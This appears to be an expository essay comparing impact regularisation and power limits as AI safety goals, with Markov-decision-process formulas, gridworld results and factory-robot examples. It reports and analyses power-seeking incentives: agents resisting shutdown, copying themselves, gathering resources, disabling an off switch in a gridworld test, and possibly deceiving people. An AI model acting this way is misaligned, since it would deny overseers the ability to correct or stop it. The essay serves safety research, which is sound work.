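# Whether limiting an AI agent's impact and limiting its power are the same safety goal

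## Two worries about a capable agent, and how they are modelled

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions to achieve a goal. Its designers usually express the goal as a score to raise, such as the number of parts delivered or games won. The score nearly always leaves out something the designers care about, and the agent's picture of the world may also be wrong. Some AI safety researchers look for restraints that would keep an agent tolerable despite these flaws. One proposed restraint limits the agent's side effects, meaning changes it makes to the world that its task did not require. Another limits the agent's power, meaning its ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Either would make an agent more cautious, but it is not obvious whether they are different restraints or the same one described in two ways.

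Turner's (2022) doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, uses a factory robot to show which mistakes in a goal do serious damage. If a badly chosen reward sends the robot to the wrong place, the designers can correct the reward and have lost little, but if the robot breaks costly machinery because they left machinery out of the reward, the correction comes too late. The same robot could also fail by taking a master key from the supervisor's desk to speed up its deliveries. Every machine would still work, and the factory floor would look the same. But the robot could now do many things it couldn't do before, most of them unrelated to deliveries, and if its goal turned out to be wrong, the people in charge would have a more capable machine to correct.

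### How each worry entered the literature

The worry about power appeared in print first. Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources with no regard for anyone's safety. It would not need malice to do this. Omohundro (2009) reasons in *AGI-08 Talk* that a robot cannot play chess once someone has switched it off, and that space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal.

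Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis: certain intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, reasoning better, and acquiring technology and resources. A modest goal does not obviously remove the incentive to pursue these aims. An agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could make them, then spend spare resources on repeatedly checking the count, because each check adds a little certainty and the agent has no other use for the resources. Bostrom grants, however, that an agent that has no easy way to expand, or has rivals of similar strength, may find that acquiring more is not worth the effort.

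Limiting impact began as an answer to this same worry, though its standard example is now a broken vase. Impact here means how much difference an agent's action makes compared with a baseline, which is the course of events without that action. *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a forum post of about 2012 by the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong, proposed penalising an AI in proportion to how much the world with it differs from the world without it. Under this penalty, a paperclip-making AI should make its few thousand clips and leave the rest of the universe alone.

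One commenter objected that any action, however small, sets off chains of accidental consequences, and predicted that the AI would deploy technology on a massive scale to cancel them and force the world back onto its original course. On this view, a huge penalty would produce an agent that exerts a great deal of power. Another commenter replied that the AI can always do nothing. If the most it can gain from its task is 1, it will never accept a plan with an expected penalty above 1, so a measure that reliably assigns a penalty above 1 to massive intervention would rule the intervention out. The same commenter doubted that anyone would find such a measure that was also useful outside simple cases.

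Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, worked the proposal out at length. They presented it as an alternative to writing safe goals, because if a general limit on impact held, even a crude goal such as "filter spam" would be safe in a very powerful AI. One of their designs tracks millions or billions of unrelated facts about the world, from the air pressure in Dhaka to the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hoped that no AI could gain great power without affecting some of these facts, so the limit on impact in this early work was partly a way to detect gains in power.

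In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set aside superintelligence to focus on accidents that researchers could study immediately. They described a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water in its path. The designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could still damage electrical sockets, walls, and anything else they hadn't thought to list. If its reward covers only one aspect of a large environment, the robot is indifferent to the rest and will cause major disruption there for a tiny advantage in its task. Amodei and colleagues expected such disruptions to be bad on average because the existing state of a room or a city partly reflects what people want, so a change made without regard to their wishes is more likely to make it worse than better.

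In that paper, Amodei and colleagues also discuss limiting an agent's power as a way to avoid side effects. One approach they list is to keep the agent out of positions where it could easily cause them. For example, they would rather a cleaning robot not bring a full bucket of water near delicate electronics, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, separated the two worries again. An agent that seeks power may actively work against efforts to contain the damage it does, whereas the damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown is passive. Carlsmith's example of the milder case is an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. People may suffer badly, but Carlsmith judges this AI much less dangerous because it has not tried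 to acquire more computers or to resist removal. The argument concerns threats to humanity's whole future, and the distinction is persuasive on that scale, but it does not lessen the harm to the town without electricity.

Turner's thesis puts both worries under one title but treats them as two technical problems. Turner illustrates the problem of impact with a robot that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room. The problem of power is about when agents tend to seek power. Turner offers a method for reducing an agent's impact by penalising changes in what the agent could achieve, but says the thesis contains no method that reliably prevents power-seeking. The title is about avoiding power-seeking and the method is for reducing impact, so it matters how the two problems are related.

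### The decision-process model

Some critics think the worry about power projects human instincts onto machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) responds by stating the issue in a Markov decision process, a model that contains situations, choices and scores but no instincts. Most formal work on side effects uses the same model.

The model has a set of states, each a complete description of the situation, and a set of actions. A transition function $T(s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. A reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the score for that step. One action, the no-op $\varnothing$, is to do nothing. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in every state. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, so an agent with a low $\gamma$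 gives little weight to later rewards.

The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. The highest value that any policy achieves from state $s$ is $V^*_R(s)$. The value of an action follows from it:

$$Q_R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p_{s'}\, V^*_R(s')$$

Here $p_{s'}$ is the probability, given by $T(s,a)$, that the next state is $s'$. $Q$ is the reward for taking $a$ now, plus the discounted value of wherever $a$ leads, assuming the agent acts as well as possible from then on.

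A model of the factory robot needs only three states. In the ordinary state, the lathe is intact and the robot has no key, so it must take the long way round the lathe and delivers one part to the workbench per step. If it shoves the lathe aside, the lathe breaks, and from then on the robot delivers two parts per step by the direct route. If it takes the master key, it can use a locked corridor and also delivers two parts per step. Shoving the lathe or fetching the key takes one step, during which the robot delivers nothing. The reward is the number of parts delivered, and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

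| Action in the ordinary state | Reward now | Next state | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver by the long way | 1 | Ordinary | 17.2 |
| Shove the lathe aside | 0 | Lathe broken | 18 |
| Take the master key | 0 | Key in hand | 18 |
| No-op | 0 | Ordinary | 16.2 |

Two parts per step forever are worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + ... = 20, and one step of delay reduces that to 18. A robot that always took the long way would collect only 10, but the long way scores 17.2 in the table because $Q$ is calculated as if the robot takes it once and then switches to something better. Breaking the lathe and taking the key therefore tie for best, and the reward does not distinguish either from acceptable conduct. The no-op has a high score for the same reason as the long way. Its score is for a robot that idles for one step, which delays it slightly and leaves both bad options open, and not for a robot that never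 acts.

The robot's choice depends on how patient it is. Going the long way forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, and either bad option is worth $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the robot prefers the bad options only when $\gamma$ is above one half. A more impatient robot would just deliver parts. But impatience doesn't prevent bad behaviour in general, and it is especially unhelpful for side effects, because knocking over the vase saves time immediately, which gives an impatient robot a strong reason to do it.

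Much of the later argument relies on two features of the model. First, $V^*_R$ makes sense for any reward function $R$, including goals that nobody has given the agent. If $R$ counted bolts turned on the lathe, one per step, the ordinary state would be worth 10 and the broken-lathe state 0, even though the robot's actual goal is to make deliveries. Turner calls $V^*_R$ attainable utility, meaning how well the agent could do at a given goal from its current state if it tried. Second, the model distinguishes a mistaken goal, which is a wrong $R$, from a mistaken belief, which is a wrong estimate of $T$ or of the current state, as when the robot takes a working lathe for scrap.

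The model also makes simplifications that matter especially for power. In its basic form, the agent sees the whole state, and other people appear only as part of $T$, as regularities in what happens next. The model therefore treats the supervisor who might take the key back as part of the factory.

### What "the same goal" could mean

Whether limiting impact and limiting power are the same goal depends on what "same" requires, and there are three reasonable readings.

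In the strictest sense, the two goals are the same only if their definitions are equivalent. Suppose one formula measures the impact of each action and another measures the power the agent gains from it. The formulas must agree on every action in every environment, apart perhaps from a change of units, such as inches to centimetres. If they rank two actions differently in even one environment, such as a factory, the goals are not the same in this sense. Researchers have proposed several measures of both impact and power, so the answer could also depend on which two are compared.

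The two restraints can be compared by the behaviour they produce, which may matter more to someone on the factory floor than the formulas do. For any reward function and discount factor, Turner and colleagues define the set of optimal policies as those that achieve the highest value from every state. Different reward functions can share that set; doubling every reward, for instance, changes the values but not the choices. Designers could subtract a penalty for impact from the robot's reward in one case and a penalty for power gain in the other, then compare the resulting optimal policies. If the policies match, the two restraints lead to the same behaviour in that environment, but this proves little about other environments. If the lathe did not block the direct route and the robot had to smash it to reach the key, a large enough penalty on either impact or power gain would stop the same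 action, but only because of the room's layout.

On the loosest reading, the question is only whether achieving one goal is enough to achieve the other, which may be true in just one direction. Victoria Krakovna, who works on side effects, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that many catastrophic outcomes can be seen as side effects. Her example is an AI that is given the task of making paperclips and turns the earth into them, with the loss of the earth as a side effect. If she is right, a good enough limit on side effects would prevent the worst things an agent might do with power. Turner and Multicore suggest the reverse in *Impact Regularization*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's online reference. Agents with goals of their own seem to have reason to do catastrophic harm only in order to gain power, so a penalty on gaining power might prevent the catastrophe. That penalty would leave many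 side effects uncovered, since a robot could avoid it entirely and still break the lathe. Anyone who claims that one restraint is enough therefore has to specify what it is enough for.

The answer may depend on how the question is read. If the two measures were identical, they would lead to the same behaviour at equal strength, so either restraint could replace the other. But identical behaviour would not show that the measures are identical, because two measures with quite different definitions might still lead a robot to the same choices in every factory anyone is likely to build.

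## What is meant by an agent's impact

Comparing a limit on impact with a limit on power requires an exact definition of each. Most proposed measures of impact have three parts, which Naiff and Goel (2023) identify in their review, *Low-impact agency*: a baseline, a measure of how far the actual world differs from it, and a model that predicts what each action will do. For example, someone who says that the factory robot had a large impact when it shoved the lathe is assuming that the lathe would otherwise have stayed whole, that a broken lathe counts as a large change, and that shoving a lathe breaks it.

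Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the general form of a reward with an impact penalty, which in simplified notation is:

$$R_{\text{total}}(s_t) = R(s_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, s'_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the actual state at step $t$, $s'_t$ is the baseline state at the same step, $d$ is the measure of difference, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily impact counts against the task.

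The weight $\lambda$ also has to be set so that the penalty deters side effects but not effects that the task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, illustrate this with an omelette. An agent can't make one without breaking eggs, so the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for the eggs. But if the agent breaks a vase to save a few steps, the penalty should outweigh the gain.

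Finding a weight that does this may be dangerous. Designers could start with a penalty so heavy that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might change nothing and the next one might take the AI straight past useful behaviour into dangerous behaviour.

### The choice of baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. It works if only the agent changes the world. Otherwise it gives the agent a reason to stop other people from changing things, a fault that Krakovna and her co-authors call interference.

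They demonstrated this in a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares, representing a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the dish. With the starting-state baseline and either of two otherwise successful measures of difference, the agent took the dish off the belt. It did so because the world can't return to a state with sushi once the customer has eaten it, and the penalty is the same whoever caused the loss.

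The inaction baseline removes this fault by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi, so the agent receives no penalty for letting it happen. Armstrong and Levinstein use a version in which the AI was never switched on. To give that event a real probability, they suggest sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The gridworld experiments use a simpler version, in which the agent takes the no-op action at every step.

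But the inaction baseline can give an agent a reason to undo its own good work, a behavior known as offsetting. In another gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. With several of the measures tested, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break.

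Turner and his co-authors introduced the stepwise-inaction baseline to prevent an agent from rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then breaking it to match what would have happened without the agent. At each step, the agent compares the result of its latest action with the result of doing nothing at that step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it. But comparing the two states only one step later would miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, its destruction is part of the baseline. The agent therefore has to simulate what follows from each option if it takes no further action, then compare the outcomes.

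This baseline can fail when the agent is driving a car. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing will soon crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would therefore not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Lindner and colleagues note that going back to the inaction baseline doesn't always help, since the agent may have taken over from a human when the car was already moving. They consider it an open problem to find a safe baseline for any task that needs continuous control.

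The stepwise baseline also removes the incentive for offsetting that people would want. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close it, because the vase would have survived if the agent had stayed at home.

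Krakovna told AXRP that this changed her mind. Earlier experiments had convinced her that the stepwise baseline was clearly better, but she now prefers something closer to the inaction baseline, with a task reward that doesn't encourage bad offsetting. For example, designers could reward the agent for every step on which the vase is intact, not just for rescuing it. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent that keeps earning rewards after it finishes its task has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. If so, fixing the impact measure this way would create one of the motives that Omohundro warned about in discussing power.

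The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, raised another difficulty. If an AI invents a cure for cancer, people live longer, which has countless good consequences. Designers could not list them all in the reward to protect them from offsetting. Krakovna said she had no good answer. Naiff and Goel suggest comparing the agent's plan with inaction over a limited period. The agent would then have a reason to close a door it had just opened, but not to reverse a change from years ago that people have since come to rely on.

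### Measuring change in the world

The second part of the definition is a measure of difference. A count of displaced atoms would be useless, because every action moves atoms and the differences spread. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this with their long list of unrelated facts, or features. Let $V_w$ be the values on that list in a possible world $w$. If $X$ means that someone switched the AI on, their penalty is:

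$$d = \max_{w}\left|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\right|$$

For each possible list of feature values, the AI estimates how probable that list is with the AI on and with it off. The penalty is the largest gap between the two probabilities across all lists. Nobody has to measure the features, since the AI only needs its best estimate of the probabilities. Designers have to leave out features too closely tied to the AI itself, such as its own electricity use, but they could include the electricity use of the whole county.

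The use of probabilities is meant to exclude accidental effects that nobody could foresee. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter chooses Alice over Bob partly because the AI served apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. The consequence is large, but the AI could not have predicted it, so making the breakfast should count as low impact.

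This protection weakens as the AI improves at prediction. Lindner and colleagues argue that in a chaotic environment, an agent with a powerful physics engine would find that ordinary movements change a great deal. A heavy penalty would then stop it from doing anything, while a light one would let it act but might not distinguish a harmless change in the weather from serious damage. They suggest comparing probabilities averaged over all outside disturbances, but knew of no working penalty that did this. Feature measures may therefore work worst for highly capable agents, which are the kind Armstrong and Levinstein designed theirs for.

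Even if an agent's effects could be predicted perfectly, measuring the wrong features could give a misleading picture of its impact. Naiff and Goel cite Armstrong's example of an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth's orbit, so that after a billion years the planets are far from where they would have been. If impact were measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial in comparison.

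Armstrong and Levinstein also considered measures that depend less on a list of features. One treats an AI as low impact if people in the future could hardly tell that it had existed. Another focuses less on the state of the world and more on what that state is good for. It uses a large set of utility functions, each a numerical account of what someone might want, and treats the AI as low impact if knowing that it was switched on makes little difference to the expected value of any of them.

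### Measuring change in what the agent can do

Relative reachability takes a different approach by comparing the states that an agent can still get to. It starts from the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$:

$$\text{Reach}(x,y) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x,y)}\right]$$

$N_\pi(x,y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at $y$, lower if $y is farther away, and 0 if the agent can never get there. When $\gamma$ is 1, reachability depends only on the chance that the agent ever reaches $y$.

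The simplest penalty based on this is one minus the reachability of the baseline state. But once the agent has done anything irreversible, the penalty is at its maximum, and a hundred broken vases cost no more than one. Relative reachability corrects this by averaging the losses over every state in the set $S$:

$$d_{RR}(s_t, s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\text{Reach}(s'_t, s) - \text{Reach}(s_t, s),\ 0\big)$$

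The factory robot makes a convenient example. Suppose that it can put the master key back in one step but can't repair the lathe, and that $\gamma$ is 0.9. These are the reachabilities in the three-state model:

| From | To ordinary | To lathe broken | To key in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (the baseline) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Lathe broken | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Key in hand | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |

If the robot breaks the lathe, it loses 1 on the first state and 0.9 on the third, for an average of 0.63 over the three. If it takes the key, it loses 0.1 and 0.09 on those states, for an average of 0.06, so the penalty is a tenth as large. Taking the key also makes the key-in-hand state easier to reach, but the formula counts any gain as zero. Even if the key opened every door in the building, the newly reachable rooms would add nothing to the penalty.

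Krakovna and colleagues showed that relative reachability is one case of a general form, which they call a value-difference measure:

$$d_{VD}(s_t, s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

Each $x$ is a possible source of value, $V_x$ is how much of it the agent could obtain from a state, $w_x$ is its weight, and $f$ determines which changes count. In relative reachability, each $x$ is a state to be reached and $f$ counts only losses. In the attainable-utility measure, which underlies attainable utility preservation (AUP), each $x$ is an auxiliary goal and $f$ is the absolute value, so gains count as much as losses.

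The researchers tested these measures in a gridworld where a box blocks the way to a goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to where it can still be moved, though the agent can't restore the exact starting position. The simple unreachability penalty failed with every baseline because it gave both routes the maximum penalty. Relative reachability and the attainable-utility measure led the agent to take the longer route.

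The choice of $f$ affected whether an agent disabled its off switch in one test. The switch would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when either measure counted only losses, and left it alone when the measure also counted gains. This is probably because an agent that stays on can do more than one that has shut down, and only a penalty on gains discourages that gain. The result did not hold in a similar gridworld where interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. Still, a penalty that counts gains in the agent's abilities is partly a penalty on power gain, even if its designers introduced it to prevent side effects. It also makes the agent less able to bring about changes that people want.

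A measure of an agent's total ability can miss losses that these sums would register. One such measure is empowerment, which is how much control an agent has over its future. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that destroys the sushi on a belt and puts a vase in its place. The agent may have gained as many options as it lost, so its empowerment could be unchanged, and a penalty on lost empowerment would then be zero. Relative reachability compares the options one by one, so it would register the loss of the sushi.

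### Defining side effects by future tasks

The relative-reachability formula has intuitive appeal, but Krakovna told AXRP that it had seemed somewhat ad hoc. Her 2020 paper derives a similar formula from the reason side effects matter. Breaking a vase matters because someone may later want the agent to put flowers in it, and would not matter if nobody ever used the room again.

The method therefore gives the agent an extra reward for being able to complete tasks it might receive later:

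$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V^*_i(s)$$

$F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next, and $V^*_i(s)$ is how well the agent could do at that task from state $s$. The weight $\beta$ sets how much future tasks matter. $D(s)$ is 1 if the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ otherwise, with $1-\gamma$ interpreted as the chance that the task ends at any given step. In the experiments, each future task is to reach a particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal.

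On its own, this reward leads to interference, because an agent rewarded for keeping its options open will save the sushi. An agent with no task should have no reason to depart from the baseline policy, so the researchers say an agent has an interference incentive if some policy would earn more than the baseline when the task reward is set to zero.

To meet this condition, they add an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy up to that point. Both agents then attempt the future task, and the real agent collects its reward only when both have arrived. If the real agent needs $n$ steps and the reference agent needs $n'$, the reward in a world without chance is $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$. Arriving early earns nothing extra, and if the reference agent can never complete the task, the real agent gets nothing for being able to. Saving the sushi no longer pays. The same expression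 can be rewritten as:

$$\gamma^{\max(n,n')} = \gamma^{n'} - \max\big(\gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{n},\ 0\big)$$

The first term depends only on the baseline, which the agent can't affect. The second is the relative-reachability penalty for that task. Krakovna and colleagues proved that the method removes interference incentives when the environment involves no chance. When chance is involved, they are less sure what the agent should compare itself with. If a visitor knocks over the vase one time in ten, the agent should let it happen then and still avoid breaking the vase the other nine times. It could not tell from an average over all ten which kind of occasion it was in.

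They tested the method in the sushi and box gridworlds, a third gridworld with a vase on the shortest path, and two puzzles where boxes stand between the agent and some coins. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
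| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Neural network, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Neural network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

A reward for being able to return to the start fails in the coin puzzles because coins vanish when the agent collects them. The agent loses the extra reward whatever it does, so it has no incentive to avoid pushing boxes against the walls. The exact future-tasks method with a baseline made no errors, but it ran out of memory on the puzzle with three boxes. A neural network that estimated the same reward could handle that puzzle, but the agent still caused about one side effect per episode. The method works as intended in very small worlds where doing nothing has a clear meaning, but the approximation used for three boxes already weakens it.

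### Whose ability should count?

Unlike the feature measures, relative reachability and similar measures concern what the agent itself can do. An agent's abilities hardly change when a vase breaks on the far side of the planet, as Turner has pointed out, so a penalty on changes in those abilities would miss the breakage. A feature measure could catch it if the vase were on its list of features.

An agent could also build a second machine to act for it. Naiff and Goel report Armstrong's finding that this can get around a limit on gains in the agent's own ability, because the second machine's abilities don't count. The second machine doesn't get around a limit on losses. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a forum post, argues that a measure of the world's state under the inaction baseline avoids the problem, since it doesn't matter which machine made the change.

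A limit on losses may be too weak if the agent is powerful. Naiff and Goel observe that a sufficiently powerful agent has so many actions available that it could do drastic things and still be able to achieve its goals. If they are right, an impact limit based on the agent's own abilities may not hold unless something also limits its power.

Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2019) argues in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* that researchers, including himself, should have asked why people feel that some events are a big deal, rather than how different two states of the world are. His answer is that an event has an impact on someone if it changes their ability to get what they want. In a decision process, this means that the event changes $V^*_R$, where $R$ describes what that person wants. What the person feels, however, depends on what they believe about the change.

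Turner tested the idea that impact is a change in the identity of objects, and listed many counterexamples, such as losing one's keys, failing a critical test at college, and being locked in a room. In each case the objects involved remain much the same, but the person can do far less. An event must change something physical to have an impact, but many physical changes have no impact.

Turner also appeals to what happens when people revise their whole view of what exists. Naiff and Goel give the example of someone who loses their religious faith and may stop regarding private blasphemy as serious, although the act itself has not changed. This shift is hard to explain if impact is mainly a property of the world's state.

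Filan doubted that analysing the word "impact" was the right place to start. Designers want to prevent certain kinds of bad behaviour, so he would collect examples of it and look for what they have in common. Turner replied that he had chosen his approach mostly for exposition, and that people's intuitions happen to lead to what a low-impact AI should do, which is to avoid catastrophically reducing what people can achieve. Another commenter, johnswentworth, found a problem with using the account as an AI's objective. People can want things that don't exist, such as happy ghosts, and an AI that preserves their estimate of how well they can do might deceive them. Turner agreed, and added that such an AI might distract a driver who was about to notice a cliff. He said the formal version was not yet good enough to use as an explicit objective.

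Turner further divides impact by how many goals it affects. He imagines creatures who want only to hoard pebbles. Losing their pebbles is a disaster for them but matters little to anyone else, so he calls it value impact. A meteor striking the Earth is a disaster for nearly everyone on it, including the pebble-hoarders, because they can't pursue their goals if they die. He calls this objective impact because it matters to those affected whatever their goals are, though it wouldn't affect pebble-hoarders on a distant planet. A promotion can have both kinds of impact, because someone may value the position itself and the extra money is useful for many things.

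Objective impact on someone is therefore close to a change in their power, if power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. This makes the two safety goals more alike, but they still differ because impact concerns the power of the person affected, not the agent's. If the robot takes the master key, an impact measure like Turner's counts what the supervisor can no longer do, while a limit on the robot's power applies to its new abilities.

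### Can a measure of impact ignore human values?

Limiting impact was appealing partly because designers would not have to specify what people care about. But Krakovna told AXRP that she largely agrees with the researcher Rohin Shah that no impact measure can be both useful and independent of values. She gave Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but the spill may be a serious loss if the water is special in some way. The agent can't tell which it is without knowing something about what people want.

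Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant. It is rewarded for production and penalised for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction releases a small amount of toxic waste, and another releases a larger amount of harmless waste, such as oxygen. The penalty favours the toxic reaction. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't help, since a heavy penalty leads the AI to shut down the plant and a light one still leaves a risk of toxic waste. The same penalty would discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

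One objection is that if a measure of impact needs human values, designers might as well teach the agent those values instead. Krakovna replied that the measure can include some information about values, for example by giving more weight to the states people care about most. She was unsure whether this is easier than learning values in general, but thought that a separate term for low impact would make the agent's reward easier to interpret. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post on DeepMind's safety research blog, suggests that keeping an agent able to pursue the right goal may be more feasible than guaranteeing that it learns to pursue it.

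Naiff and Goel give more specific reasons to expect the task to be easier. A measure that overstates impact makes the agent less useful but no more dangerous, so designers can overestimate when they are unsure. People who disagree about what is good may also agree about which acts have a large impact. For example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have said that invading Poland was a high-impact act. When people do disagree about impact, the agent could use the highest estimate anyone gives. These arguments are plausible, though using the highest estimate could leave the agent with very few permitted actions. Naiff and Goel still list it as an open question whether an agent can learn impact from human data more easily than it can learn reward.

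Turner thinks that whether an impact measure needs information about human values depends on what the measure is for. To prevent an agent from running over two cats instead of two pigeons, designers have to tell it how people value cats and pigeons. He expects that they would not have to give a very capable agent this kind of information to stop it from seeking power on a catastrophic scale. If he is right, designers could limit an agent's power without first working out what people care about, but they could not fully limit its side effects that way.

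## What is meant by an agent's power

The factory robot that takes the master key may never open a door with it. People who worry about power still object to the theft, because the robot could now open every door. Power in this sense is a capacity, which an agent has whether or not it uses it. An agent gains power when this capacity is greater than it would have been after a no-op. Nobody can observe a capacity directly, so limiting power requires a way to estimate it, and the main proposals disagree even about how much power the key gives the robot.

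### Resources and influence

The most familiar way to describe an agent's power is to list its resources, such as money, energy, computers, passwords and keys. An auditor could check such a list, and it includes much of what Omohundro and Bostrom expected agents to pursue. But a resource gives an agent power only through what it lets the agent do. A master key is useless once someone has changed the locks, and an agent can become more powerful without acquiring anything, by learning how to do something new.

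Information-theoretic empowerment measures only the influence an agent could have, so an agent does not lose empowerment by sitting still. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and its later sensor readings, which is the largest amount of information, in bits, that its choice of actions could carry into those readings. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that if chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor states the agent could produce.

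Suppose the robot in the three-state factory can sense which state it is in. From the ordinary state it can reach any of the three states in one step, so its empowerment is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits. Once the lathe is broken, only one future is possible, so its empowerment is 0 bits. With the key in hand, it can keep the key or put it back, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Over two steps it could also put the key back and break the lathe, which brings its empowerment back to about 1.6 bits. Whether the robot loses empowerment by taking the key therefore depends on the number of steps counted. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of this number is arbitrary, and describe a small environment in which the empowerment of one state differs between even and odd numbers of steps, however long the horizon.

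Empowerment also doesn't depend on what anyone wants. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig compare it with a measure built from the probability that a person would achieve each goal on a list if they tried. They prove that a high enough score on the second measure guarantees some empowerment, but high empowerment does not guarantee that the person can achieve any of the goals. Suppose an assistant can give its supervisor one of two control panels. One has ten switches for ten coloured lamps that nobody looks at, which gives 10 bits of empowerment. The other has a dial with four settings, one for each outcome the supervisor might ever want, which gives 2 bits. An assistant that maximised the supervisor's empowerment would install the lamps. In the paper's simulations of random environments,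 these measures and a related third one were correlated, but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

### Turner's POWER

Turner and his co-authors start from a view common among philosophers, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In a decision process, attainable utility already expresses how well an agent could do at one goal. Their measure, POWER, averages it over many:

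$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions, which here depend only on the state. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the current state, because the agent cannot control which state it is already in. The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step, so the result does not grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

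A small graph from Turner and colleagues illustrates this. An agent starts at a junction with three exits and can't return after leaving. One exit leads to shutdown, a single state the agent can never leave. The left exit leads to a room with spots A and B. The agent can stay at A indefinitely, but if it moves to B, it must return to A on the next step. The right exit leads to a room with spots C and D, and the agent can stay at either. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1.

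| State | Options from there | POWER | POWER at $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Remain | $1/2$ | 0.50 |
| A | Remain, or alternate between A and B | $\frac{2/3 + \gamma/2}{1+\gamma}$ | 0.59 |
| C | Remain, or move to D and remain there | $2/3$ | 0.67 |

One random number between 0 and 1 averages one half, and the larger of two averages two thirds. From C, the agent can stay at whichever spot is better. From A, it can be at B only every other step, so A's average falls between one half and two thirds.

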